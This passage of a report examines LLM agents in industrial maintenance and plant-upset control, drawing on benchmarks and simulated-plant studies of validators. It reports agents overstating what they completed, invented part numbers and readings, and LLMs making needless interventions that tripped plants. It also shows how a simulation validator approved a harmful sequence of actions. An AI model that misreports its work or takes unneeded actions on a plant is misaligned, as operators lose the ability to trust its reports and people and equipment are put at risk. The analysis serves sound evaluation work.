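When the retrieved passages don't contain a part number or a limit, the LLM may invent a plausible one. Ordinary software can reject any part number that is missing from the pump's parts list. Checking against the whole warehouse catalogue is weaker because it would accept a part for a different pump. The software should copy pressure, temperature and torque limits from the approved document instead of letting the LLM retype them.

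Past work orders carry a different risk, because they record what technicians did and not whether it worked. For example, ten records of a leaking pump seal might show that technicians replaced the seal in eight cases and realigned the shaft in two. An assistant that copies the most common repair will recommend a new seal. But if six of the eight new seals leaked again within three months and neither realigned pump did, the shaft was probably the problem. Software can look for failed repairs by counting repeat jobs on the same machine. Zhou and Patel include a function that finds these patterns, but they use it to schedule preventive maintenance. In this example, that could lead to replacing the seal every three months and leaving the shaft misaligned.

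Adding more documents doesn't remove these errors. *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting* (Ben Yosef, 2025) reports that an expert found an LLM's advice on an industrial process more specific as the model received more domain knowledge. Specific advice is easier to carry out, even when it comes from the wrong manual.

### AssetOpsBench

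The main public test of LLM agents on maintenance work is IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It has 141 tasks, written with reliability engineers and based on four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 failure-mode entries and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. Patel, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 135 public industrial datasets and found only one that included work orders or similar operating context.

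Four specialist agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders. Of the tasks, 42 need more than one agent. One task asks for Chiller 9's energy consumption in a coming week. The chiller was switched off and its power readings were all zero, so the correct answer is that there is too little data for a forecast.

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In the first, a supervising LLM calls one specialist at a time and sees each result before choosing the next step. GPT-4.1 did best with this method, completing 65% of the tasks. In the second, an LLM plans all the steps in advance. With this method, GPT-4.1 completed only 38%, and the best LLM completed 46%. A fixed plan suits repair work poorly because the next step often depends on what the last check found.

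Smaller LLMs did much worse on work orders than on the other tasks. Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, completed 18 of 22 failure-mode tasks but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed 18 failure-mode tasks and 7 work-order tasks. Patel and colleagues also found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. In a plant, a planner could therefore believe that the software has raised a work order when it has not.

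Letting the specialists ask the supervising LLM for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 59% to 66%, just above GPT-4.1. Llama 4 Maverick also judged the answers, so its own results call for some caution. Four human experts checked a sample of 40 tasks and agreed with its judgments more than with those of the alternatives. All the LLMs tested were old by late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to the models now on sale.

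A later competition used the same benchmark. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, found that the top public score for planning was 8 of 11 tasks (72.73%). Every team had to use the same 2024 model, Llama 3 70B. For carrying out plans, 13 teams' public scores did not predict their scores on 11 hidden tasks. The public leader dropped from 8 correct to 5, and two teams rose from 5 to 7. With only 11 tasks, chance can easily shift a score by 15 percentage points, so a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's demonstration on a dozen familiar cases.

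Many of the errors on the benchmark came from handling data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, found invented equipment numbers, made-up sensor readings and wrong counts of events. They put the records into a graph database, which stores the links between machines, sensors and failures, and had GPT-4 write database queries instead of reading the records itself. Its score rose from 65% to 82–83% on 139 of the tasks. Both work for the company that makes the database, so an independent repeat would be valuable. They also report 99% for a version without an LLM, but they wrote its rules for these tasks, and 53 of its 139 answers did not come from a database query.

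When the database has no failure modes for a type of machine, the system can use an LLM to generate some and label their source when storing them. That label needs to appear in the final work order, because otherwise a technician could mistake unverified LLM output for an engineer's failure-mode table.

### A decision-support tool in use

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Condition Insight Agent, another IBM system. Ordinary software first summarises a machine's work orders, meter readings and matching failure modes. An LLM receives only this summary. It writes observations and recommendations, and rates the machine as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". The system separately calculates a rating using fixed rules and compares it with the LLM's. This comparison can catch a wrong rating,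 but it does not show that a recommended repair is right.

The LLM's rating matched the rules about 90% of the time with detailed instructions and about 70% with a plain request. The detailed instructions included the rating criteria, so the higher figure mainly shows that the LLM followed them and doesn't show how many of the machines needed attention.

A second LLM judged that fewer than 1% of the statements lacked support in the evidence. It scored each statement from 1 to 3, and only a 1 counted as unsupported. A statement that was partly supported but went beyond the data would score 2, so one that correctly described a pump's history but then recommended an unjustified repair could be left out of the unsupported count.

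O'Donncha and colleagues evaluated the system on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. It rated a substantial share of them "Not Enough Data", which is better than guessing but does not help the planner. Maintenance staff estimated that reviewing one asset by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The system produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds, though a person still has to check it. Staff sometimes overrode the advice, mainly because they had local knowledge or knew about upcoming changes. The study does not report how often they did so, or whether assets failed less often.

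### Whether technicians follow the advice and failures fall

There is little independent field evidence from process plants. Researchers at IBM, which sells maintenance software, wrote or co-wrote the studies of AssetOpsBench, the AssetOpsBench competition, the chiller work orders and Condition Insight Agent. None of these studies compares failures in plants with and without AI advice.

The closest field evidence comes from a large private truck fleet, which in early 2020 gave its technicians an AI tool that warned them when a truck had a high risk of breaking down. Economists who studied the alerts and the technicians' repair decisions estimated that the tool brought the technicians' beliefs closer to the true risk and cut annual maintenance spending by $240 to $480 a truck. This result is encouraging but may not carry over to plants, because a fleet has many similar trucks to learn from,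 while a refinery may have only one compressor of a given type.

Research on other kinds of advice suggests that technicians will follow only some of a system's recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reviews studies in which people, particularly experts, preferred their own judgement to an algorithm's. In one experiment, people were less reluctant to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output. If technicians act on half of the correct recommendations, a tool that could have prevented ten failures prevents five. Technicians can also be right to reject a recommendation, because they may have information the system lacks, such as that someone replaced a bearing last week.

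Measuring whether a tool reduces failures takes many machines. Suppose 5% of pumps fail each year and a plant owner wants to know whether the tool halves that rate. If the pumps were randomly split into two groups and staff saw the tool's advice for only one, each group would need about 900 pumps to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Few sites have that many comparable pumps, so several would have to pool their results.

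A single plant can still learn something by recording whether the technician accepted each recommendation, what they found, what they did and whether the fault came back. What the technician found matters most when they replace a part, such as a pump bearing, because if the pump then runs normally, the vibration data alone cannot show whether the old bearing would have failed.

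## Recommending operating changes during an upset

During an upset, an operator has minutes to notice that a recommendation is wrong, while a planner reviewing a recommended repair usually has days. The process also keeps changing while the operator reads the advice, and a wrong action can cause the trip that the operator is trying to prevent.

### How upset advice differs from repair advice

In the stuck-valve example, the temperature takes twelve minutes to rise from the alarm at 88°C to the trip at 100°C. Suppose an AI tool needs four minutes to recommend a lower feed rate, the operator needs two minutes to check and make the change, and the reactor takes another five minutes to stop heating. The temperature peaks at 99°C, but if the operator takes two minutes longer, the plant trips.

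An operator can't isolate a running unit from the units connected to it, as technicians isolate a pump before opening it, so a change to the feed can upset equipment downstream. This happened at Toledo.

Doing nothing is often the right choice during an upset, because control loops absorb many disturbances by themselves. An unnecessary change to a running plant can push a healthy unit past a limit, which is a more serious risk than wasting some money on an unneeded inspection.

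### The propose, validate, execute pattern

An LLM may suggest a sensible action in one call and an impossible one in the next, so researchers usually put a check between the suggestion and the plant. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Monitoring software sends the LLM the plant's current state, the suspected fault and relevant facts about the equipment.
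2. The LLM proposes an action from a fixed list.
3. A validator, which is separate software, checks the proposal against fixed limits, a simulation or both.
4. If the proposal passes, the control system carries it out, in some designs only after a person approves it. If it fails, the validator returns the reason and the LLM tries again.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over.

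The fixed list of permitted actions limits the damage a bad proposal can do. Typically, the LLM can change a setpoint (the target for a control loop), start a spare pump or run a prepared procedure, but it can't move a valve directly. The safety instrumented system can still trip the plant whatever the LLM proposes.

Suppose the limits for the reactor allow a feed rate between 60 and 100 tonnes an hour and a change of at most 10 at a time. The LLM proposes a cut from 90 to 70. The validator rejects it because the step is 10 tonnes an hour too large, and the LLM proposes 80 instead. This check takes almost no time, but it can't show whether 80 is low enough to stop the reactor heating up. To test that, a forward simulation starts from the plant's current state, applies the proposed change and calculates the temperatures, pressures and levels that would follow.

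Simulations take longer, so the tool has time for fewer attempts. The tutorial therefore recommends telling the LLM which limit an attempt broke and by how much. It also advises against using an LLM when a set of rules already covers the problem, when the plant needs a response within milliseconds, or when there are only a few possible faults.

### SABIC's test on a simulated plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), an August preprint from the petrochemical company SABIC, tested the pattern on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. Alhazmi switched off two parts of a published control scheme for this plant: the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, and the override loops, which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. The remaining basic control could not handle the worst disturbances.

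The LLM could switch either part back on. It could also change any of nine setpoints, run one of four prepared procedures (such as a 25% production cut), do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. It received a summary of the alarms, the trends and the estimated time to each limit. The software called the LLM after a new alarm and at regular checks, up to 12 times in each 48-hour episode. It applied the LLM's accepted actions three simulated minutes later.

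The validator first checked each action against fixed limits. For setpoint changes and for switching on the trims or overrides, it then ran a six-hour simulation. It rejected an action if the simulation predicted that, compared with doing nothing, the action would cause a trip or bring one forward by more than six minutes. It also rejected actions that cut the safety margin on pressure or temperature too far.

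Each of the 13 scenarios ran with three different sets of random measurement errors, making 39 episodes. In five scenarios, basic control handled the disturbance on its own. In another five, which Alhazmi calls safety-critical, the reactor pressure rose under basic control until the plant tripped. The remaining three changed the required product grade by more than basic control could follow.

| Configuration | Episodes within limits | Trips | Cause named at least once | LLM cost per episode |
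|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 of 39 | 15 | – | – |
| Full published control scheme | 39 of 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 0 | 33 of 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 of 39 | 1 | 32 of 39 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 of 39 | 2 | 30 of 39 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 of 39 | 0 | 29 of 39 | $0.07 |

In one safety-critical episode, the mix of reactants drifted and the pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. Claude Sonnet 5, the main LLM in the study, tested the composition trims in the simulation and then switched them on. It later cut production and adjusted the reactor level. Under basic control alone, the plant tripped after about six hours.

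In the safety-critical episodes, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up production for a slightly larger safety margin. It ran one reactant feed about 19% below the rate that the full control scheme maintained. The pressure peaked at 2,774 kilopascals on average, compared with 2,797 under the full scheme and a trip limit of 3,000.

The LLM also overlooked problems that the summary did not state explicitly. When the required share of one product fell from 54% to 40%, Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of the three episodes, and the share stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary had listed the target and the measured value side by side, but not the difference between them. After Alhazmi added the difference, the LLM corrected the share every time, to within 0.2 points of the target on average.

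### What the LLM added to a fixed rule table

Alhazmi also tested a fixed rule table with the same summary, action list and validator. Its generic rules cut production when the pressure was critical, switched on the protective parts if alarms persisted and adjusted the matching setpoint after a level alarm. The table kept the plant within limits in all 15 safety-critical episodes, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, so an LLM was not necessary to prevent these trips.

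The difference was in diagnosis, where Claude Sonnet 5 named the correct cause in all 15 episodes and the rule table did so in only two. Knowing the cause matters afterwards, when someone has to repair the fault and restore production. But the comparison favours the LLM, because the rules respond to alarms and are not designed to identify a cause. A specialist classifier would have been a stronger baseline.

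The scoring was also generous. The LLM chose from 12 labels, and an episode counted as correct if it chose a correct one in any of its calls. If only one label was correct, random guessing would find it at least once in 12 calls about 65% of the time. Alhazmi reports that accuracy was consistently lower when only the final diagnosis counted. Four of the five safety-critical scenarios involved the same imbalance of reactants, so 15 correct answers cover very few kinds of fault.

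### Three trips and many needless interventions

The four LLM configurations ran 156 episodes in total, and three ended in a trip. Claude Sonnet 5 caused one of these at low reasoning effort, when it mistook a reactant imbalance for a sticking valve. It switched on the override loops instead of the composition trims, and the stripper filled until the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort, it diagnosed the same episode correctly and kept the plant running. This single pair of runs is weak evidence that longer reasoning prevents trips.

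GLM-5.2 caused the other two. In one, it correctly identified a reactant imbalance and switched on the trims, but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. Its further corrections overfilled the stripper. In the other, the right response was to do nothing, because the random disturbance in the feed would have corrected itself. GLM-5.2 instead diagnosed several faults at once and made a series of changes that drained the stripper, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.

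Across the four configurations, the LLM acted in 42 (70%) of the 60 episodes that required no action. Only one of those 42 led to a trip. At a rate of one trip in 60 episodes, a plant with 120 such disturbances a year would have two more trips a year than under basic control. A single trip is too few for a reliable estimate, but a plant owner should count the trips the tool causes as well as those it prevents. Interventions that cause no trip can still reduce production.

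### Why removing the validator changed no outcome

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes with Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, first without the simulation check and then with no validator. The plant stayed within limits in every episode both times.

In the original run, the validator's simulation check never rejected an action, and its fixed limits rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. When the software applied those three unchanged, the plant still stayed within limits. Claude Sonnet 5 could also run the simulation itself before proposing an action, so it could discard bad ideas. Throughout, the LLM could choose only from a fixed list of actions, so it never controlled the valves directly.

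This result supports Alhazmi's claim that the good decisions came from the LLM and not from repeated rejections. It doesn't show that a plant can do without a validator. Alhazmi tested only the best-performing LLM without the validator, and the fixed limits had rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2. But the validator had also approved the actions that led to all three trips.

### How a simulation can approve a harmful sequence

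A forward simulation uses the software's model of the plant to predict what an action will do. Alhazmi's simulation was not given the true disturbance and could use only what the software inferred from the measurements. It also checked one action at a time.

In a hypothetical example, a vessel is 60% full and the plant trips if the vessel empties. An undetected disturbance is draining it by 4 percentage points an hour. The LLM proposes a change that will drain it by another 3 points an hour. The simulation leaves out the disturbance and predicts a level of 42% after six hours, so the validator accepts the change.

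Two hours later, the vessel is only 46% full because it has been losing 7 points an hour. The LLM proposes a second change of the same size. The simulation now uses a loss of 6 points an hour and predicts a level of 10% after six hours, so the validator accepts this change too. The true loss is 10 points an hour, and the plant trips 4.6 hours later. Without either change, the vessel would have emptied 15 hours after the start.

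Both of GLM-5.2's trips developed this way, through a series of actions that each passed the check. A longer simulation would not help, because it would omit the same disturbance. A better safeguard is to compare each prediction with what happens next. In the example, the simulation predicted 54% after two hours, but the gauge read 46%. That 8-point gap is a good reason to block further changes until someone explains it. Alhazmi's software gave the LLM this kind of comparison, but the validator's rules did not use it.

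### What the SABIC test leaves open

Every result comes from a simulation of one plant. The scenarios also suited the action list, because switching on the trims or overrides was enough to solve all five safety-critical ones. Alhazmi acknowledges that a fault with no ready-made remedy would be a harder test. Even if the 39 episodes were independent, seeing no trips in any of them would rule out only a true trip rate above about 7%, with 95% confidence. The episodes repeat 13 scenarios, so they provide weaker evidence than that.

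The scoring counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, the same as a trip. That was reasonable here, since the full control scheme could recover the plant every time. In a real upset, shutting down may be the best available action. A plant owner should include test cases where shutdown is the right answer and score the tool on whether it recommends shutdown in time.

Alhazmi concludes that an LLM can manage abnormal situations without a human in the loop, but did not compare the LLM with human operators. An experienced operator might also have switched on the trims, and might have left the harmless disturbances alone. Such a comparison is feasible. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in the control room of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of participants had on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI panel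 that suggested the cause and the response.

### Fault recovery when the tool knows the fault

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg tested the same pattern on two smaller simulated plants. One was a mixing unit with four tanks, and the other was a stirred-tank reactor with a cooling jacket. In the mixing unit, the LLM chose the next operating step and which pumps and valves to switch on. In the reactor, it changed the setpoints for temperature, level and feed flow. A simulation then tested each proposal, and a rule-based check decided whether the result was acceptable.

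Each LLM faced each fault ten times. The table shows the successful runs, with the average time per run in brackets.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 (36 s) | 10 (39 s) |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 (34 s) | 5 (33 s) |
| Mixing unit: blockage | 10 (34 s) | 10 (51 s) |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 (31 s) | 6 (42 s) |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 (32 s) | 10 (45 s) |
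| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 (51 s) | 9 (43 s) |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 (51 s) | 10 (37 s) |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 (54 s) | 4 (51 s) |

The study gives GPT-4o-mini's total for the mixing unit as 51 of 60, but the model's scores for the five faults add up to 41 of 50. The higher total probably includes ten fault-free runs.

Retries corrected some mistakes but not others. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini always found settings that worked, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini failed every time its first proposal was wrong, even with feedback from the validator. When a pump in the mixing unit was weakened, GPT-4o-mini correctly planned to use the bypass pump but then switched on the weakened pump as well.

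These success rates measure only the last step of the work, because monitoring software had already identified the fault for the LLMs. The simulation also included that fault, so this test didn't have the blind spot in Alhazmi's. Vyas and colleagues point out that a simulation can check a recovery only if engineers have already modelled the fault.

### OperAItor's comparison of five validators

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a November study from Imperial College London, tested what different validators contribute, using a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms, 11 interlocks and a spare for each of its five main pumps. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without intervention, 18 ended with the plant stopped.

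The LLM could change setpoints, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate some auxiliary equipment or do nothing. The study compared five ways of checking its proposals:

- **No validation:** the software checked only that the command was possible.
- **LLM review:** a second call to the same LLM judged the proposal.
- **Simulation:** the software simulated the next 30 minutes and looked for a full recovery, or at least an improvement on doing nothing.
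- **Rules:** the LLM had to cite readings from a trusted record, name the hazard and show that the action followed the plant's procedures.
- **Rules and simulation:** a proposal had to pass the rules and then a 30-minute safety check.

The table gives the number of stops in 20 scenarios, with the average seconds per decision in brackets. In the first column of results, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the other columns, the LLM made one decision per fault episode unless a new top-priority alarm or pump failure occurred.

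| Validator | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (21) | 7 (8) | 7 (66) | 7 (76) | 13 (138) |
| LLM review | 11 (29) | 6 (20) | 7 (96) | 7 (66) | 15 (164) |
| Simulation | 5 (167) | 7 (118) | 7 (336) | 7 (405) | 12 (109) |
| Rules | 5 (42) | 5 (28) | 8 (219) | 7 (196) | 7 (90) |
| Rules and simulation | 6 (143) | 7 (99) | 7 (398) | 7 (361) | 9 (191) |

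No validator was best for every LLM. Simulation and rules helped most when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly, which gave it more chances to do harm. But the repeated-decision runs also used a different diagnosis method and gave different feedback, so the number of decisions may not be the only reason. Except for one fewer stop with GPT-5 nano, LLM review made little difference or made things worse, perhaps because an LLM that misunderstands a fault may approve its own mistake.

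The rules helped Llama 3.2 3B most, cutting its stops from 13 to 7. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, it took no action without validation but started the spare within two and a half minutes with the rules. The form the LLM had to complete, or the feedback on its errors, may have prompted it to act. Rejecting bad actions can't explain the change, since there were none to reject.

In one scenario, bad advice made the plant trip sooner. The reflux drum, which collects condensed liquid at the top of the column, started to leak. Without the simulation check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the control loop drew out even more liquid. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no action. With the check, the software lowered the feed rate and raised the temperature at the top of the column, which reduced the demand for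 liquid from the drum. The plant kept running until the leak ended.

More information did not reliably prevent such errors. In a separate test on six difficult scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz added an operating manual and details of the control loops to the prompt. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining.

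Most configurations failed the same seven scenarios, which probably explains why seven is the most common result in the table. In four of these scenarios, the condenser lost cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within limits. A validator can't produce a recovery that isn't on the action list. In these cases, a useful tool would alert the operator early that the plant needs a controlled shutdown.

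The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, including its active faults, so one used at a real plant would do worse. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. They report savings of $209,000 to $265,000 for GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral with validation, out of a possible $399,000 or so. But about 90% of the possible savings comes from avoiding stops, which they assumed cost $20,000 each, so the dollar figures add little to the stop counts.

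### Decision time in a moving plant

OperAItor paused the simulated plant while the LLM and validator worked. The pause makes the comparison between validators fairer, but it means the results don't show how a slow decision would affect a running plant.

When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant tripped 414 seconds later. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took 405 seconds per decision on average. If the plant had kept running during the decision, that would have left nine seconds to start the spare pump, even if the decision had begun the moment the first pump failed. GPT-5 nano with the rules took 28 seconds, which would leave more than six minutes. A seven-minute decision would matter much less for a slower fault, such as the reactor sensor error that took over three hours to trip the plant.

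A plant owner can avoid the delay for faults with a known remedy. Of the 11 scenarios that most configurations could recover, eight involved a failed pump with a working spare. Many plants already have control logic that starts the spare within seconds, without an LLM. The owner should add that logic first and then test whether an LLM prevents any additional stops.

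## Testing a tool before people rely on it

A tool that did well in a simulation or at another company's plant can still fail on a new site, so the plant owner has to test it there. The safest tests, such as those on past data, should come first, because a wrong answer in a running plant can cause a trip.

### Four tests in order

| Test | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Past data | Would the tool have caught this plant's earlier faults? | It misses faults that the existing alarms caught, or gives more alerts than crews can check |
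| Simulated faults | Does it cope with dangerous faults that the plant has never recorded? | It recommends something that would trip the plant, or answers too late |
| Shadow mode (live data, but nobody acts on the output) | How often is it right in this plant today? | The same false alarm keeps coming back, or live readings arrive too late to use |
| Limited live use | Do people act on its advice, and do failures or trips become rarer? | Crews fall behind, staff ignore the alerts, or needless interventions cause trips |

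The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* recommends that plants test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, and in production last. The guidance includes a fictional project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets that include 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and only rare false alarms.

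The owner should set targets before each test, because people who have worked on a tool for months may be tempted to accept a weak result. A target of "rare" false alarms needs a number, such as no more than five a week. If the tool combines an LLM with a specialist model, the owner should also score the specialist model alone on the same cases.

### Past data and the problem of leakage

The first test is to run the plant's past records through the tool and compare its alerts with the faults that maintenance staff confirmed. The result means little if the tool was trained on data from the same machines.

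Suppose a model learns from vibration recordings of ten bearings, five healthy and five damaged. Each bearing vibrates slightly differently, so the model can learn to recognise each one and remember whether it was damaged, without learning how damage changes the vibration. If the test uses other recordings of the same ten bearings, the model may score almost 100% and then fail on an eleventh. Researchers call this data leakage, because the training data contains information about the test answers.

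Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured how much leakage inflates scores on three public sets of bearing recordings. They kept each trained neural network fixed and changed only the test recordings, so the drop in scores could not come from training on fewer bearings. The table gives the AUC (50% is chance), averaged over fault types, for networks that used the raw vibration signal.

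| Dataset | Test on later parts of the training recordings | Test includes other recordings of the training bearings | Test on new bearings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Paderborn | 99% | 87% | 54% |
| Ottawa | 99.9% | 90% | 87% |

On the Paderborn bearings, the score fell from nearly perfect to almost chance level. Each Case Western network learned from only three recordings, all of damaged bearings, so the 63% score measures how well the networks told types of fault apart. The Ottawa score probably fell least because that dataset includes every bearing in both healthy and damaged condition, so a network couldn't tell whether a bearing was damaged just by recognising it.

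Leakage is still common in research. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis. Eight divided the recordings at random, nine divided them by operating conditions such as load, and one did not explain its method. None reported keeping the test bearings separate from the training bearings, and 16 of the 18 claimed scores above 98%.

Leakage can also lead a buyer to the wrong tool, because it favours models that are good at memorising. When Vieira and colleagues tuned several models and tested them only on new bearings, the best neural network scored 75% on the Case Western data. A random forest, a simpler model that used the calculated fault frequencies, scored 85%. But when set to catch 90% of outer-race faults, the random forest also falsely flagged 42% of the recordings that had no such fault.

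A plant owner can prevent leakage by keeping all recordings of a bearing in either the training set or the test set. Plants often label their data by sensor rather than by bearing, so Vieira and colleagues suggest testing on sensors that the model has not seen. But neighbouring sensors can pick up the same bearing, so it is safer to hold back whole groups of sensors or whole machines. More recordings of the same few bearings are also a poor substitute for recordings of different bearings. With the amount of training held constant, the models did better when the recordings came from more bearings.

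Process readings taken three minutes apart are nearly identical, so dividing them at random puts near-copies of the test readings into the training data, which can make the tool look more accurate than it is. The owner should train the tool on earlier months and test it on later ones. The averages used to scale the readings should also come only from the earlier months. If the supplier tries several models and reports the best, the owner needs to test that model on further records that weren't used to choose it.

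### Why most alerts can be false

Even if a tool's detection rate has been measured properly, maintenance crews can't use it alone to predict how many of their alerts will be real, because that also depends on how rare faults are.

Suppose a company monitors 2,000 machines and two of them have a fault this week. The detector catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy machines.

| | Machines | Alerts |
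|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2 | 2 × 95% = 1.9 |
| Healthy | 1,998 | 1,998 × 2% = 40 |
| Total | 2,000 | 41.9 |

Only 1.9 of the 41.9 alerts, or 4.5%, are real. On a test set with 100 faulty and 100 healthy machines, the same detector would give 95 real alerts and two false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be real. Both figures are correct, but only the 4.5% applies to the alerts the crew gets in a week. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises owners to compare the expected false alarms with how often real faults occur (the base rate).

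The inspections may still be worth their cost. In the earlier example of a $5,000 inspection, 4.5% is above the simple rule's threshold of 2.5% but below the stricter threshold of 7.8%.

The crew may run out of time before it runs out of money. If each inspection takes two technicians four hours, 42 inspections take 336 working hours, a full week's work for more than eight people. A crew that can manage only ten inspections a week, and picks them at random, will reach fewer than one in four of the faults the tool detected. The other alerts wait, and another 42 arrive the next week.

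For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one healthy machine in 1,000. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. A second check is often better. Suppose a technician takes a handheld reading on each flagged machine, which confirms 90% of real faults and 5% of false alarms. That leaves 1.7 real alerts and 2.0 false ones, so 46% are real and the week's inspections fall from 42 to about four. The second reading must use different evidence, though, or the noise that caused a false alarm may also cause the second reading to confirm it.

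The 95% figure may also be uncertain. If it comes from catching 19 of 20 past faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

### Simulated faults

Few plants have records of their most dangerous faults, so the second test creates such records. The simplest method is to alter past data, for example by adding 8 tonnes an hour to one flow meter's readings, and check whether the tool detects the error.

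Testing a tool on old records with altered readings works only if no control loop uses those readings. Suppose a temperature sensor in a cooled reactor starts to read 5°C too low. In a real plant, the loop would reduce the flow of cooling water, and the reactor would heat up until the sensor showed the target temperature again. The displayed temperature would then look normal, even though the reactor was too hot. Subtracting 5°C from the old temperature readings doesn't reproduce these changes. For such faults, the owner needs a simulator that includes the control loops. Connecting the simulator to real control hardware also reveals delays and communication errors.

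The simulation has to continue after the fault ends. In one scenario that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, repeated throughput cuts dealt with the immediate fault but drained the distillation column's reflux drum. In two runs, the plant tripped after the fault had ended. Both runs would have counted as successes if the test had stopped when the fault did.

The results for each scenario are more useful than the total score, because a supplier could report a nearly perfect total for the same tool by leaving out the seven scenarios that most configurations in that study failed.

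Test scenarios have to stay separate from the ones used to develop the tool. Alhazmi developed the LLM's instructions on a separate pilot set and finalized them before the main test. But he tested one correction on the same scenarios that had exposed the problem. The correction helped the LLM notice an off-target product grade, but only new scenarios could show whether the LLM now notices other problems of the same kind.

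### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the tool catches all 30 faults in a test. A tool that misses 10% of faults would still do this about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so at the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only miss rates above about 10%.

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of cases, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the exact formula for the number of cases needed:

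number of cases = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − miss rate)

| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Faults the tool must catch without a miss |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

A company that sees two a week would need almost three years to collect 299 faults. Testing alone therefore can't show that a tool is reliable enough to replace a safety instrumented system.

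The formula assumes someone fixed the alarm threshold before the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, who studied software that checks the ages of shop customers, chose the threshold afterwards so that the software made no errors on under-age customers. They warn that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. A supplier could do the same by lowering the threshold until the tool catches all 30 faults. Almost any detector can pass such a test if it gives enough false alarms, so the owner should ask for the numbers of misses and false alarms at a single threshold chosen in advance.

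The cases must also be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Alhazmi's 39 simulated episodes without a trip were not independent, because they came from 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement errors. He had also chosen scenarios in which the plant's existing controls gave the same kind of outcome in all three runs.

If the three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 13 separate results, and the upper limit on the trip rate would rise from about 7% to 21%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, because when other configurations tripped the plant, they did so in only one of the three runs, so the repeats added some information. For the five scenarios in which basic control always tripped the plant, five separate results would rule out only trip rates above 45%.

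These limits also assume the scenarios were a random sample of the upsets the plant will face, but they were not. Engineers who assess nuclear protection software face a similar problem, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious limits for it. A plant owner with a fixed simulation budget should usually spend it on simulating more kinds of fault, with fewer repeats of each.

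### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool reads live data and records its alerts, but operators and maintenance crews work as they did before. Shadow mode is the first test of the tool on the plant's current equipment, with missing readings and delayed laboratory results.

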